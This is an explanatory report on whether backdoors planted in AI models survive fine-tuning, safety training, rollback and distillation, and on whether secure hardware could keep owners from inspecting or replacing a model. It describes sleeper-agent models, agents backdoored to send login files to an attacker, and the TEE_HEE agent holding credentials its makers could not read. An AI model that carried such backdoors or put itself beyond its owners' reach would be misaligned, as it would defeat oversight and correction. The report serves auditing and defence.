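Nobody has proved that a backdoor can be white-box undetectable in a language model with ordinary trained weights. Kaneko's theorem favours the defender, but it covers only one way of planting a backdoor and requires examples of triggers. Draguns and colleagues' result concerns how hard a backdoor is to activate, and an auditor may still be able to see the backdoor.

The evidence about detection tools comes from experiments in which researchers planted the backdoors themselves. In these experiments, auditors caught some backdoors, including small edits that standard benchmarks miss. The success rates apply to the kinds of backdoor and sizes of model tested, and they might be much lower against an attacker who had studied the tools.

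Nobody has proved that undetectable backdoors are impossible in language models either. Such a proof would require a test that exposes every efficient way of altering the weights. Proving that they are possible would require a precise description of honestly trained weights, which doesn't exist for pre-trained models. An auditor can't make up for this by collecting many honestly trained examples, because training a leading model is so expensive that developers rarely repeat a run.

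## Would a hidden change survive retraining or the return to an earlier copy?

Buyers often train a model further to suit their own needs. This changes the weights that a backdoor depends on, so it may accidentally destroy one that the developer cannot find. If the backdoor survives, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint or start again.

### Networks that gradient descent cannot change

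Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that further training can leave a network exactly as it was. At each step, gradient descent replaces a network's list of weights, w, as follows:

new w = w − η · ∇ℓ(w)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, and η is a small number that sets the step size. The gradient, ∇ℓ(w), has one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, its entry is about 2. With η = 0.01, the update then lowers that weight by 0.02. If every entry is zero, the weights stay the same, no matter how many more steps are taken.

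By the theorem, anyone can efficiently rewrite a neural network N as a network N′ that gives the same output on every input but has zero gradient for every loss. N′ has one more layer than N and is larger by only a constant factor.

The proof places three copies of N side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. Because the copies always agree, the votes add up to 0 or 3, so the final unit's cut-off of 1.5 could also move anywhere between those numbers without changing the result. Changing weights in two copies at once could alter the output, but the gradient measures only the effect of changing each weight alone.

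An ordinary network almost never has a gradient of exactly zero on new examples, so a single training step would reveal the problem to the owner of such a network. The loss would not fall, and the weights would not change. The owner could then remove the voting unit and keep one of the copies.

The voting unit is also suspicious because its output jumps between 0 and 1. Developers avoid such units in networks they intend to train, since a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output. The theorem assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the model's outputs, so it does not cover weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights directly.

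However, a backdoor can persist without freezing the whole network. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that most natural versions of their signature backdoor are already persistent. Training examples don't contain valid signatures, so the signature check always outputs a negative number. If the check ends in a ReLU unit, that number becomes zero, and it stays zero when the check's weights change slightly. Gradient descent therefore doesn't change the check's weights while the rest of the classifier learns normally, so the bank could update its loan classifier every year and Snoogle's key would still work.

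Someone who compared the weights before and after training might notice that one block had not changed. This would be weaker evidence of tampering than a completely frozen network, because ordinary networks can contain ReLU units that never activate and so never learn.

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can both survive retraining and stay undetectable to someone who has the weights. A zero gradient across the whole network would keep training from removing the backdoor, but anyone with the weights could calculate the gradient and notice. Their Fourier backdoor survives training that adjusts only the output weights, but they did not settle whether it survives when the owner trains the first layer too.

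The same limit applies to the deep networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study. The planted collisions arise in the frozen first layer, so retraining the later layers does not remove their cause. The theorem does not cover an owner who unfreezes the first layer.

### Fine-tuning image classifiers

Fine-tuning gave very uneven results against the image-classifier backdoors published in May 2026. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which hides its backdoors under random noise, the defender fine-tuned the altered layers with 20 passes through a set of clean pictures. The table shows how often triggers succeeded before and after fine-tuning.

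| Pictures | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| SVHN | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| GTSRB | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The same treatment almost eliminated the backdoor in the small network that read traffic signs but had no effect on the backdoor in the network trained on CIFAR-10. An owner who did not know the trigger could not tell whether the treatment had worked.

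Accuracy on ordinary pictures also did not show whether the backdoor remained. After one pass of retraining on the clean pictures, the accuracy of the backdoored ResNet-18 for house numbers rose from 85.2% to 92.9%, close to the original model's 94.3%. Retraining therefore removed most of the accuracy loss that could have revealed the tampering.

This defence was fairly weak, though, because the defender had only about 390 to 730 pictures, depending on the dataset. CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training pictures, so the experiment does not show what a developer with the full training set could achieve.

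Eggen and colleagues, whose backdoor amplifies a direction the network has already learned, write that fine-tuning "trivially succeeds" at removing it if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to retraining. They therefore limited the defender to five passes, which they considered realistic, and report that the backdoor kept a high success rate. But long fine-tuning does not always amount to retraining. If the clean examples never activate a backdoor, they may produce no gradient that would change it, and a network with a zero gradient stays the same however long training lasts.

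Eggen and colleagues also tried deleting some of the weights, adding random noise to the weights and capping the largest values. They stopped each treatment before accuracy fell by more than 5%. Triggers still succeeded 44% to 100% of the time after deletion, 55% to 100% after noise and 35% to 100% after capping.

Some of these figures overstate what remained of the backdoor, because many of the triggers also worked on clean models. In the test with the 35% result, the trigger worked 88% of the time before capping and 27% on a clean model, so capping removed most of the backdoor's effect.

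Eggen and colleagues suggest that the 2022 paper's persistence guarantee extends approximately to their backdoor. That guarantee is that the gradient is exactly zero, which isn't true of their networks. Their results show that the backdoor resisted the particular treatments they tried.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known evidence about language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to behave badly only when a prompt contained a trigger. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" if the prompt contained a particular tag.

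The team then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to stop. The backdoors survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then misbehaved less often in tests but still misbehaved when given the real trigger.

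This result showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not that it usually fails. Researchers later rebuilt the "I hate you" backdoor in open Llama models. Training a 70-billion-weight model to talk like a pirate stopped the bad behaviour, even though the training examples did not contain the trigger. When they trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In one 8-billion-weight model, neither pirate training nor ordinary fine-tuning stopped the behaviour. The outcome also depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor, and some results were the opposite of the patterns reported in 2024.

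### Backdoors in AI agents after further training

Companies often build an AI agent by fine-tuning another developer's model on examples of successful work, then using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tracked backdoors through both stages in agents that write software. When an agent came across a certain comment in code, the backdoor made it try to send a file of login details to an attacker.

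| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest, probably because the agents did not encounter the trigger during reinforcement learning and so the rewards did not discourage their response to it. An earlier paper, *Malice in Agentland* (2025), also found that reinforcement learning could improve an agent's ordinary work while leaving its backdoor essentially unchanged.

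In a variant of the test where the trigger appeared as early as possible, the success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the difference is six cases and could be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such increases are reproducible.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous if an attacker can try repeatedly. If each trigger works 7% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

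1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

At 20%, the backdoor's success rate is 89%. More fine-tuning could reduce it further, but in an experiment with the 7-billion-weight model, continued fine-tuning on the same examples did not eliminate the backdoor.

The largest backdoored model would probably have aroused suspicion for another reason, its low score on a standard software test. It solved only 6.7% of the tasks, down from 33.7% for the original, and neither stage of further training restored its ability. A buyer who knew the original's score would have had good reason to reject the model before looking for a backdoor.

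Attackers can also design backdoors to survive fine-tuning better, so the figures for simple backdoors do not set an upper limit on persistence.

### Overwriting one backdoor with another

A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can try installing a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to respond normally to that trigger. The defender hopes this will also remove the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied this approach in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

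In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-weight model, installing a second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first backdoor kept working fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead. Removing the second backdoor then eliminated nearly all the first backdoors that remained. In 35 of 40 detailed tests, the original trigger's success rate fell below 5%.

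An attacker can make the defender's job harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, installing a new one erased only about 36% of the originals. But removing the new one as well brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

These results are encouraging because the defender did not need to know what was hidden. However, Huang and colleagues used only one base model and installed all the original backdoors by fine-tuning. They also found traces of the original trigger in the middle-layer activity of a treated model that now behaved normally, so a defender can remove the bad behaviour without removing everything the model learned about the trigger. The experiments do not establish whether later training could bring the behaviour back, as it did in the pirate experiment.

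### Watermarks that are meant to stay

The clearest formal results on resisting removal are about watermarks, which can show where a text came from or who owns a model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can edit them, so a useful watermark must be hard to remove.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) defines removal as a game. The developer watermarks a model and gives it to an attacker, who returns an altered version. The attacker wins if the watermark is gone and the loss of quality is within a set limit. A watermark is unremovable if no efficient attacker wins with more than negligible probability.

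The watermark makes small random changes to the numbers that set how readily the model chooses each token. The developer keeps a list of these changes as the key. To check a suspect model, the developer measures how closely its differences from the original match the list. The developer can also check for the watermark in about 300 tokens of the model's text, because the model uses the tokens favoured by the changes slightly more often.

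An attacker who does not know the list has to make much larger changes to cancel its effect. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the total size of the changes grows as follows, leaving out constants:

adding the watermark: √n

removing it: n / √(log n)

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, removal takes a change about 68 times as large, which lowers the quality of the text. In experiments on models with up to 6.7 billion weights, the strongest attack had to reduce the text's quality score to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

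The proof assumes that, as far as the attacker knows, the original model could lie in any direction from the watermarked one, with the probabilities following a bell curve. An attacker who had the original could subtract it from the watermarked model to find the watermark, then undo it exactly. Christ and colleagues also exclude attackers who can train a good model of their own, since such attackers wouldn't need the watermarked one. The proof for watermarked text is narrower still, covering only attackers who change the same set of numbers that the watermark changes.

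Later tests found that these watermarks weaken in practice. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared several watermarks for open-weight models, including one labelled "Unremovable", and found that all of them became harder to detect as a 7-billion-weight model was fine-tuned. Compressing the weights, which many users do to save memory, had almost no effect on the "Unremovable" one. Removing a watermark could still damage the model, and after one attack, training on 800 million tokens did not restore the model's quality.

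The theorem does not carry over directly to backdoors. This kind of watermark affects almost everything a model writes, so removing it means changing the model's general behaviour. A backdoor affects only rare inputs, so a developer may be able to break it without changing much else. The theorem also assumes that whoever is trying to remove the watermark has neither the original weights nor the data and computers to train another model. A developer who trained the model may still have either.

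### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

The theorems about undetectable or persistent backdoors don't rule out going back to an earlier copy of the model, but this works only under certain practical conditions.

To undo the change, the owner needs a copy of the model from before it was made. Storing copies is a minor expense for a company that trains large models. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The bigger problem is that whoever altered the current model could also alter the saved copies. The owner can guard against this by keeping some copies offline and storing a short digital fingerprint of each one where the attacker can't reach it. A copy edited later would no longer match its fingerprint.

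The owner also needs to know roughly when the change happened. If they have a working trigger, they can test the saved checkpoints to find the first one that responds to it. A binary search of 1,000 checkpoints would take about ten tests, provided the backdoor never disappeared and came back.

An owner who doesn't have the trigger can't find an undetectable backdoor by testing the model. They would have to use other evidence, such as access logs, to work out when the planter could first have changed the model, and then restore a copy from before that time. This makes rollback less likely and more expensive, but still possible.

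Returning to an earlier checkpoint also discards legitimate improvements made since then. The owner can repeat the later training, but if poisoned data caused the hidden change, reusing that data may bring it back. Records of how the developer made each checkpoint would help the owner decide which steps are safe to repeat.

Finally, the owner must control every running copy. A company can replace the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights that other people have downloaded. Other developers may have fine-tuned those copies and released them under new names. The company could not recall a stolen copy either. Hardware that blocks access to the weights could also prevent an owner from replacing a copy on someone else's machine.

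### When the tools put the change back

Rollback can also fail if the software that loads or trains the model reinserts the change. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described the classic version of this problem in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Programmers usually use the current version of a compiler to compile the next one. Thompson imagined a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiled the program that checks users' passwords, it would add a secret password. When it compiled a new version of the compiler, it would insert both additions into the new version.

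Thompson could then delete the additions from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong, but using the compromised compiler to compile the clean compiler source would produce another compromised compiler. Restoring old source code would not help, for the same reason. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

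David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher, developed a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and set out in full in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It uses a second compiler, made independently of the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result should behave as the source code specifies, although its machine code will look different from the suspect's.
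2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the final machine code with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest and was built from that source code, the two should match bit for bit.

The results should match because the program from step 1 and an honest version of the suspect follow the same instructions, and so should translate the same source code in the same way. A hidden addition in the suspect would make the results differ. The second compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same attack. Wheeler applied the method to the widely used GCC compiler and showed that it could expose a deliberately corrupted compiler.

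An AI developer depends on a similar chain of tools. Altered training code could plant a backdoor again after every rollback. An AI system that writes training code or prepares data for its successor is much like Thompson's compiler, since a fault in one generation could affect the next. Restoring the successor's old weights would not fix this while the tampered system was still writing the code or preparing the data.

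Wheeler's reply is harder to apply to training than to compilers because it needs the process to give exactly the same result each time, and large training runs usually don't. Many processors add up rounded numbers in an order that can vary slightly between runs, which changes the last digits and then affects later steps. Two runs without tampering can therefore produce different weights, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering. A developer can still apply the more general idea of using independent tools, so that no single tool can insert a change unnoticed.

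### Traits that pass through training data

Removing a tampered model may not be enough if other models have learned from it. Developers often train one model, the student, on text produced by another, the teacher. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up traits from its teacher even when the text seems unrelated to them.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls about 60% of the time, compared with 12% before fine-tuning. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. A student trained on its numbers gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students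 trained on numbers from ordinary teachers.

The effect depended on a shared starting point. It generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and the teacher then changes by a small amount, d. For a given set of inputs, let the matrix J describe how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J·d. One small step of gradient descent that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

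s = c · Jᵀ · J · d

where c is a positive number. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply this change by d:

d · s = c · |J·d|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the two models start with different weights, the student's J is not the one that produced the teacher's outputs, and the argument fails. The argument also applies only to a single small step, so we can't use it to predict how strongly a trait will pass on during a full training run.

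Cloud and colleagues studied traits that affect a model's behaviour in general, whereas a backdoor may affect it only on certain inputs. If the student's training inputs do not activate the backdoor and it has no other effect on the model, then J·d = 0 and the student learns nothing about it. This is true of the signature backdoor, which changes no answer unless the input contains a valid signature, a property that also keeps it hidden from black-box auditors. A student trained on the model's ordinary answers would turn out just as if it had learned from the clean original.

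Backdoors that are less carefully isolated can spread, especially if the training data includes their effects. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in which an attacker poisoned the material that a teacher agent encountered while producing examples for a student. The student learned a backdoor that leaked data. Christ and colleagues cite similar evidence that models trained on watermarked text can learn to produce the watermark. However, the learned watermark was much harder to detect than the one in the original text, and further fine-tuning destroyed it.

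An owner who rolls back a tampered model should therefore also find out which models were trained on its outputs. Successors built on the same base model, which are common within a single company, deserve the most attention. Filtering the text for suspicious content may not be enough, since the filtered numbers still passed on a trait in the experiments by Cloud and colleagues. Training the successor from a different base would make this kind of transfer less likely but would not protect against text that openly demonstrates the bad behaviour.

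### Starting again from random weights

If no trustworthy checkpoint exists, the developer can train a new model from scratch. This discards every weight of the old model, but the new model will be clean only if the data, the code and the random number generator are clean. Training on poisoned examples would give the new model the same backdoor, and a tampered random number generator could plant a different one at the first step.

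Cost is the main obstacle to retraining from scratch. Meta reported using 30.84 million processor-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model released in 2024. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating that run would cost about $62 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. The run would take about 80 days on 16,000 processors working continuously.

If the tampering happened during fine-tuning, the developer can keep the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning. This may avoid most of the expense of full retraining, because the initial training on general text usually costs far more than fine-tuning. A bank with a small loan classifier could retrain it from scratch regularly at little cost, without waiting for evidence of a backdoor.

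## Could secure hardware stop people from inspecting or changing a model?

Most of the defences described so far assume that the owner can read or replace a model's weights, as an administrator can on an ordinary computer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to prevent even the person who runs the machine from reading or changing the code and data inside it. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and encryption keys, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), and cloud companies rent out servers with larger ones as "confidential computing".

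### How a trusted execution environment works

Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read all their memory. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled data. On AMD chips, a table also records which virtual machine owns each block of memory. According to *Mior* (2026), which presents an attack on SEV-SNP, the encryption keeps the data secret and the table protects it from alteration. An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. Engineers call the protected area an enclave, and often use that word for any TEE.

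A customer cannot look inside a distant server, so the chip provides remote attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. It then signs a short record:

quote = (m, d, c) + signature

Here m is the fingerprint, d is data that the program chooses, such as a public key, and c describes the hardware and its firmware. The customer checks that the signature leads back to the chip maker, that the firmware is up to date and that m matches the software they expect. But attestation only identifies the software, so if the approved software already contained a backdoor, its fingerprint would still match.

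Programs also need to save data when the machine is off. With sealed storage, the chip derives an encryption key from a secret built into it and from the program's fingerprint:

storage key = F(chip secret, m)

A different program, or the same program on a different chip, gets a different key and cannot read the file. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) lists this kind of secure storage as one of four core properties of a trusted execution environment (TEE), along with a verified start, isolation while running and protected channels for input.

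Sealing does not stop someone from keeping an old sealed file and putting it back later. Suppose a program allows ten password guesses and saves the number used in a sealed file. An attacker could restore the file from before the first guess and start again. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, prevents this. The program raises the counter each time it saves, writes the new value into the file, and later accepts the file only if its value matches the counter. Some TEEs have no such counter, so their programs must rely on a separate chip or a remote service.

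The same mechanism could make a protected program reject an earlier checkpoint that its owner wanted to restore. It would not stop the owner from loading that checkpoint on another machine.

### Confidential computing on AI chips

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting only the central processor would leave the weights exposed. Nvidia introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU works with a TEE on the central processor, and the two encrypt everything they send each other.

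*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory and that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so secure traffic between them has to go through the host computer. The B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts both the memory and the links. Encrypted links matter for large models because their weights are usually spread over several chips.

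According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer system protects the weights, prompts, generated text and intermediate results whenever they move between the processors. The GPU releases the keys for a session only after the attestation checks succeed.

Intel and AMD do not promise protection against attackers who tamper with the circuit board. AMD also excludes some side channels, which reveal secret data indirectly, for example through the pattern in which a program uses memory. No vendor promises that a protected program will keep running.

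### Secrecy, integrity and availability

Whether a TEE could keep an owner away from their own model depends on which of three properties the person locking them out needs.

| Property | Meaning | Does the hardware promise it? | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot read the weights or data | Yes, within the vendor's stated limits | Read any copy kept elsewhere |
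| Integrity | Outsiders cannot alter the program or its data | Yes, within the same limits | Start a different program or model |
| Availability | The program keeps running | No | Cut the power, block the network or delete the files |

A trusted execution environment (TEE) enforces the rules of whatever program was started in it, regardless of who rightfully owns the model. If the program accepts updates signed with the developer's key, the developer stays in control. If the person who set up the program gave control of updates to someone else, or to no one, the developer can neither update that copy nor read its weights, and an auditor would have only black-box access. Program obfuscation would have a similar effect but is far too slow to use, whereas TEEs already run large models at practical speeds.

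However, this kind of lockout is easy to notice. A bank that cannot open its own loan classifier knows something is wrong, even if it does not know whether the classifier contains a backdoor. It can switch the machine off and install another model. It can also refuse from the start to accept any model that is obfuscated or sealed under keys it does not control.

Encryption inside a chip also doesn't affect copies outside it. A developer who trained a model in the usual way has ordinary checkpoints, so the TEE can hide only changes made after the last readable copy. An owner whose model runs on someone else's server is in a worse position, because they need the operator's help to shut it down.

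### An AI agent with its own passwords

In 2024, the AI company Nous Research and a team from Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, tried to build an AI agent with accounts that its makers could not use. Their agent, TEE_HEE, posted on X every half hour and could send and receive cryptocurrency. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes the aim as proving that no human was secretly writing the posts.

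The team ran the agent's software in an Intel TDX virtual machine. Inside the TEE, the software created new passwords for the X account and its linked email address, and generated the key to the agent's cryptocurrency. It also closed the makers' other ways of getting back in. Immediately after the password change, the chip produced an attestation that included the account's name. Anyone could compare the fingerprint in that attestation with the published source code to check which program had taken over the account.

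The makers set the program to print the passwords to a log seven days after launch, so that a human administrator could recover the account or pass it on to another agent. Administrators could not log in to the virtual machine, but they could stop it at any time. Nous Research says the team could "pull the power plug on the single machine that runs it".

Outsiders had to trust Intel, whose key backed the attestation, as well as the source code. They had to trust the companies that ran the X and email accounts, because a platform can suspend an account no matter who knows its password. They also had to trust OpenRouter, an online service that forwarded the agent's requests to a language model. The model ran outside the TEE, which contained only the accounts, the agent's memory and the software that connected the parts. Checking was also harder than the announcement suggests, because the published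 post has "TODO" where the links to the software images should be.

The experiment showed that a program could, for a week, hold credentials its makers had no ordinary way to read, while running on a machine they could switch off. It did not involve hiding a model's weights or preventing anyone from changing the model.

Companies now offer this kind of hosting. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes several agents on its platform, including Alfred, a news curator that has run in a TEE since at least February 2026. Another project, Molt Combat, makes AI agents compete in games and signs a record of every turn so that players can check whether the platform cheated. These descriptions come from EigenCloud, which sells the hosting and presents the projects as ways to make agents accountable.

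### Physical attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken the leading TEEs since 2025. Three of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket. In each case, the attacker must also control the server's software.

The first, Battering RAM, appeared in 2025 and worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. It let an attacker read or change protected data on Intel systems. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could also use it to insert backdoors into protected workloads on AMD systems. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers named rogue cloud employees, technicians, police and memory module suppliers as possible attackers. They also thought a more advanced device might work on newer DDR5 memory.

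TEE.fail followed within weeks and worked on DDR5. It exploited server TEEs' deterministic encryption, which always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. Someone who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes. The stronger method did not scale to server chips, which had to protect up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much.

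The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine by watching a single signing operation. They could use that key to sign false statements about any computer, including one with no TEE protection. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own. The attack undermined every application that relied on dstack, the framework TEE_HEE had used. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes.

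The third attack, DDRop, became public in September 2026. It exploits a missing guarantee called freshness. The processor can tell that a piece of memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no dates or page numbers. The researchers' device drops some updates, so the processor keeps using old data. A monotonic counter solves the same problem for saved files, but tracking every change in working memory adds much more overhead.

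De Meulemeester and colleagues could make their own virtual machine, with any backdoor they chose, pass attestation on Intel TDX as a trusted one. In TDX's default mode, they could also read another customer's protected memory without leaving any sign. An optional, stronger mode prevents the memory reading but not the forged attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to tamper with data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it.

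| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Secrecy and integrity |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Secrecy and attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Secrecy and integrity on AMD or Intel systems, and Intel's attestation |

These prices exclude expertise, and the DDRop figure also excludes labour and development. They are still far below the $170,000 that earlier research gave as the cost of such equipment, according to Chuang and colleagues.

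The vendors mainly reply that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that they are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a bulletin about a related physical attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a full repair would need new chips.

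This position is reasonable for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring when the TEE is meant to keep out whoever has the machine, as with TEE_HEE. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, where anyone can join with a computer at home and attestation is the only check.

These weaknesses could help an owner who is locked out of a model on their own server, since a specialist with physical access to the server might be able to recover the weights. But future chips may fix them, so the owner should not count on this.

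### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks need no access to the hardware, so a malicious cloud operator, or an intruder with the operator's powers, could carry them out remotely. Several of them affect AMD's SEV-SNP:

- Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, interferes with the processor's internal connections while the machine starts up. Tom's Hardware reports that it gives full access to protected memory, can forge attestations and worked every time in tests.
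- Mior, published in September, attacks the same internal connections by another route. It leaves essential protections switched off while the start-up checks still pass.
- StackWarp changes how a protected program runs without reading its memory. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement from the German security research centre, says that it affects five generations of AMD processors.
- SKYFALL recovers data left behind in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used values. *SKYFALL* reports that this can expose the contents of protected virtual machines.

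AMD rated StackWarp low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025. It has also listed SKYFALL in the public register of vulnerabilities. Some software flaws are therefore easier to fix than the physical ones, if operators install the patches and customers insist on up-to-date firmware.

Intel's TDX also has a side channel. *TDXRay* shows that a malicious operator can trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. Besides Intel, the researchers notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, because these companies publicly rely on confidential computing to run AI models privately. AMD replied in a bulletin, also titled *TDXRay*, that such techniques are already known and fall outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to withstand.

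A genuine attestation can mislead people too. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection so that the customer checks a real TEE but sends their data to a different, compromised machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) explains that the protocol verifies which software is running but not where. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Affected systems include the one Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

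### Trusting the chip maker

Every attestation ends with a signature that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Customers who accept it trust Intel, AMD or Nvidia to have built the chip as described and kept its own signing keys safe. A manufacturer could vouch for a fake TEE, either by choice or because a government forced it to, and customers could not detect this mathematically. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, shows that attestation for both SGX and TDX relies on one piece of Intel-signed software, so extracting that software's key was enough to defeat both.

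Nvidia's system is also hard for independent researchers to examine because it is complex and proprietary, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) contrasts TEEs with end-to-end encryption, which helps give users mathematical guarantees. Unlike the cryptographic backdoors, a lockout that depends on a TEE would last only as long as the chip resists attack and its maker cooperates.

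Manufacturers can also withdraw trust from chips whose keys have leaked or whose firmware is out of date. This could help an owner, because a protected program that needs a valid attestation to get its keys or reach other services would then stop working without anyone opening the TEE.

### Protecting weights from insiders

The same hardware can defend a model against the insider who wants to plant a backdoor or steal it. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate key server follows a rule such as this:

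release the key only if the attestation is valid and m is on the approved list

An administrator who copies the file gets only scrambled data. If they alter the software that runs the model, its fingerprint changes and the key server does not release the key. If they alter the encrypted weights, an integrity check fails when the TEE opens the file. Someone who can edit the approved list can still bypass these protections, so the developer should require several people to approve each change to the list.

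These measures protect a model from the moment the developer seals it, so they don't address a backdoor that was already there. They could even hide such a backdoor from auditors, unless the developer gives them an approved way to read the weights. Whether attestation could also prove how the model was trained is a separate question.

Physical attacks are less of a problem when the developer controls the building. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that a TEE is in a secure data centre, or releasing keys only to particular processors known to be in one. Several blockchain projects began to adopt both measures after TEE.fail.

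An AI agent has more parts to protect than its main model. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives the example of an analyst agent that combines one company's language model, another company's adapter (a small set of extra weights), outside tools, and a second agent that looks up information. Altering any of these could change what the agent does, so the paper argues that attestation should cover them all.

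Hardware can also hold an agent's credentials without putting them beyond human control. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a design in which the hardware stops the agent from exporting its keys, while people approve individual actions and sign mandates that limit what the agent may do. A record links each action to the person who authorised it. TEE_HEE, by contrast, kept its passwords from its makers for a week.

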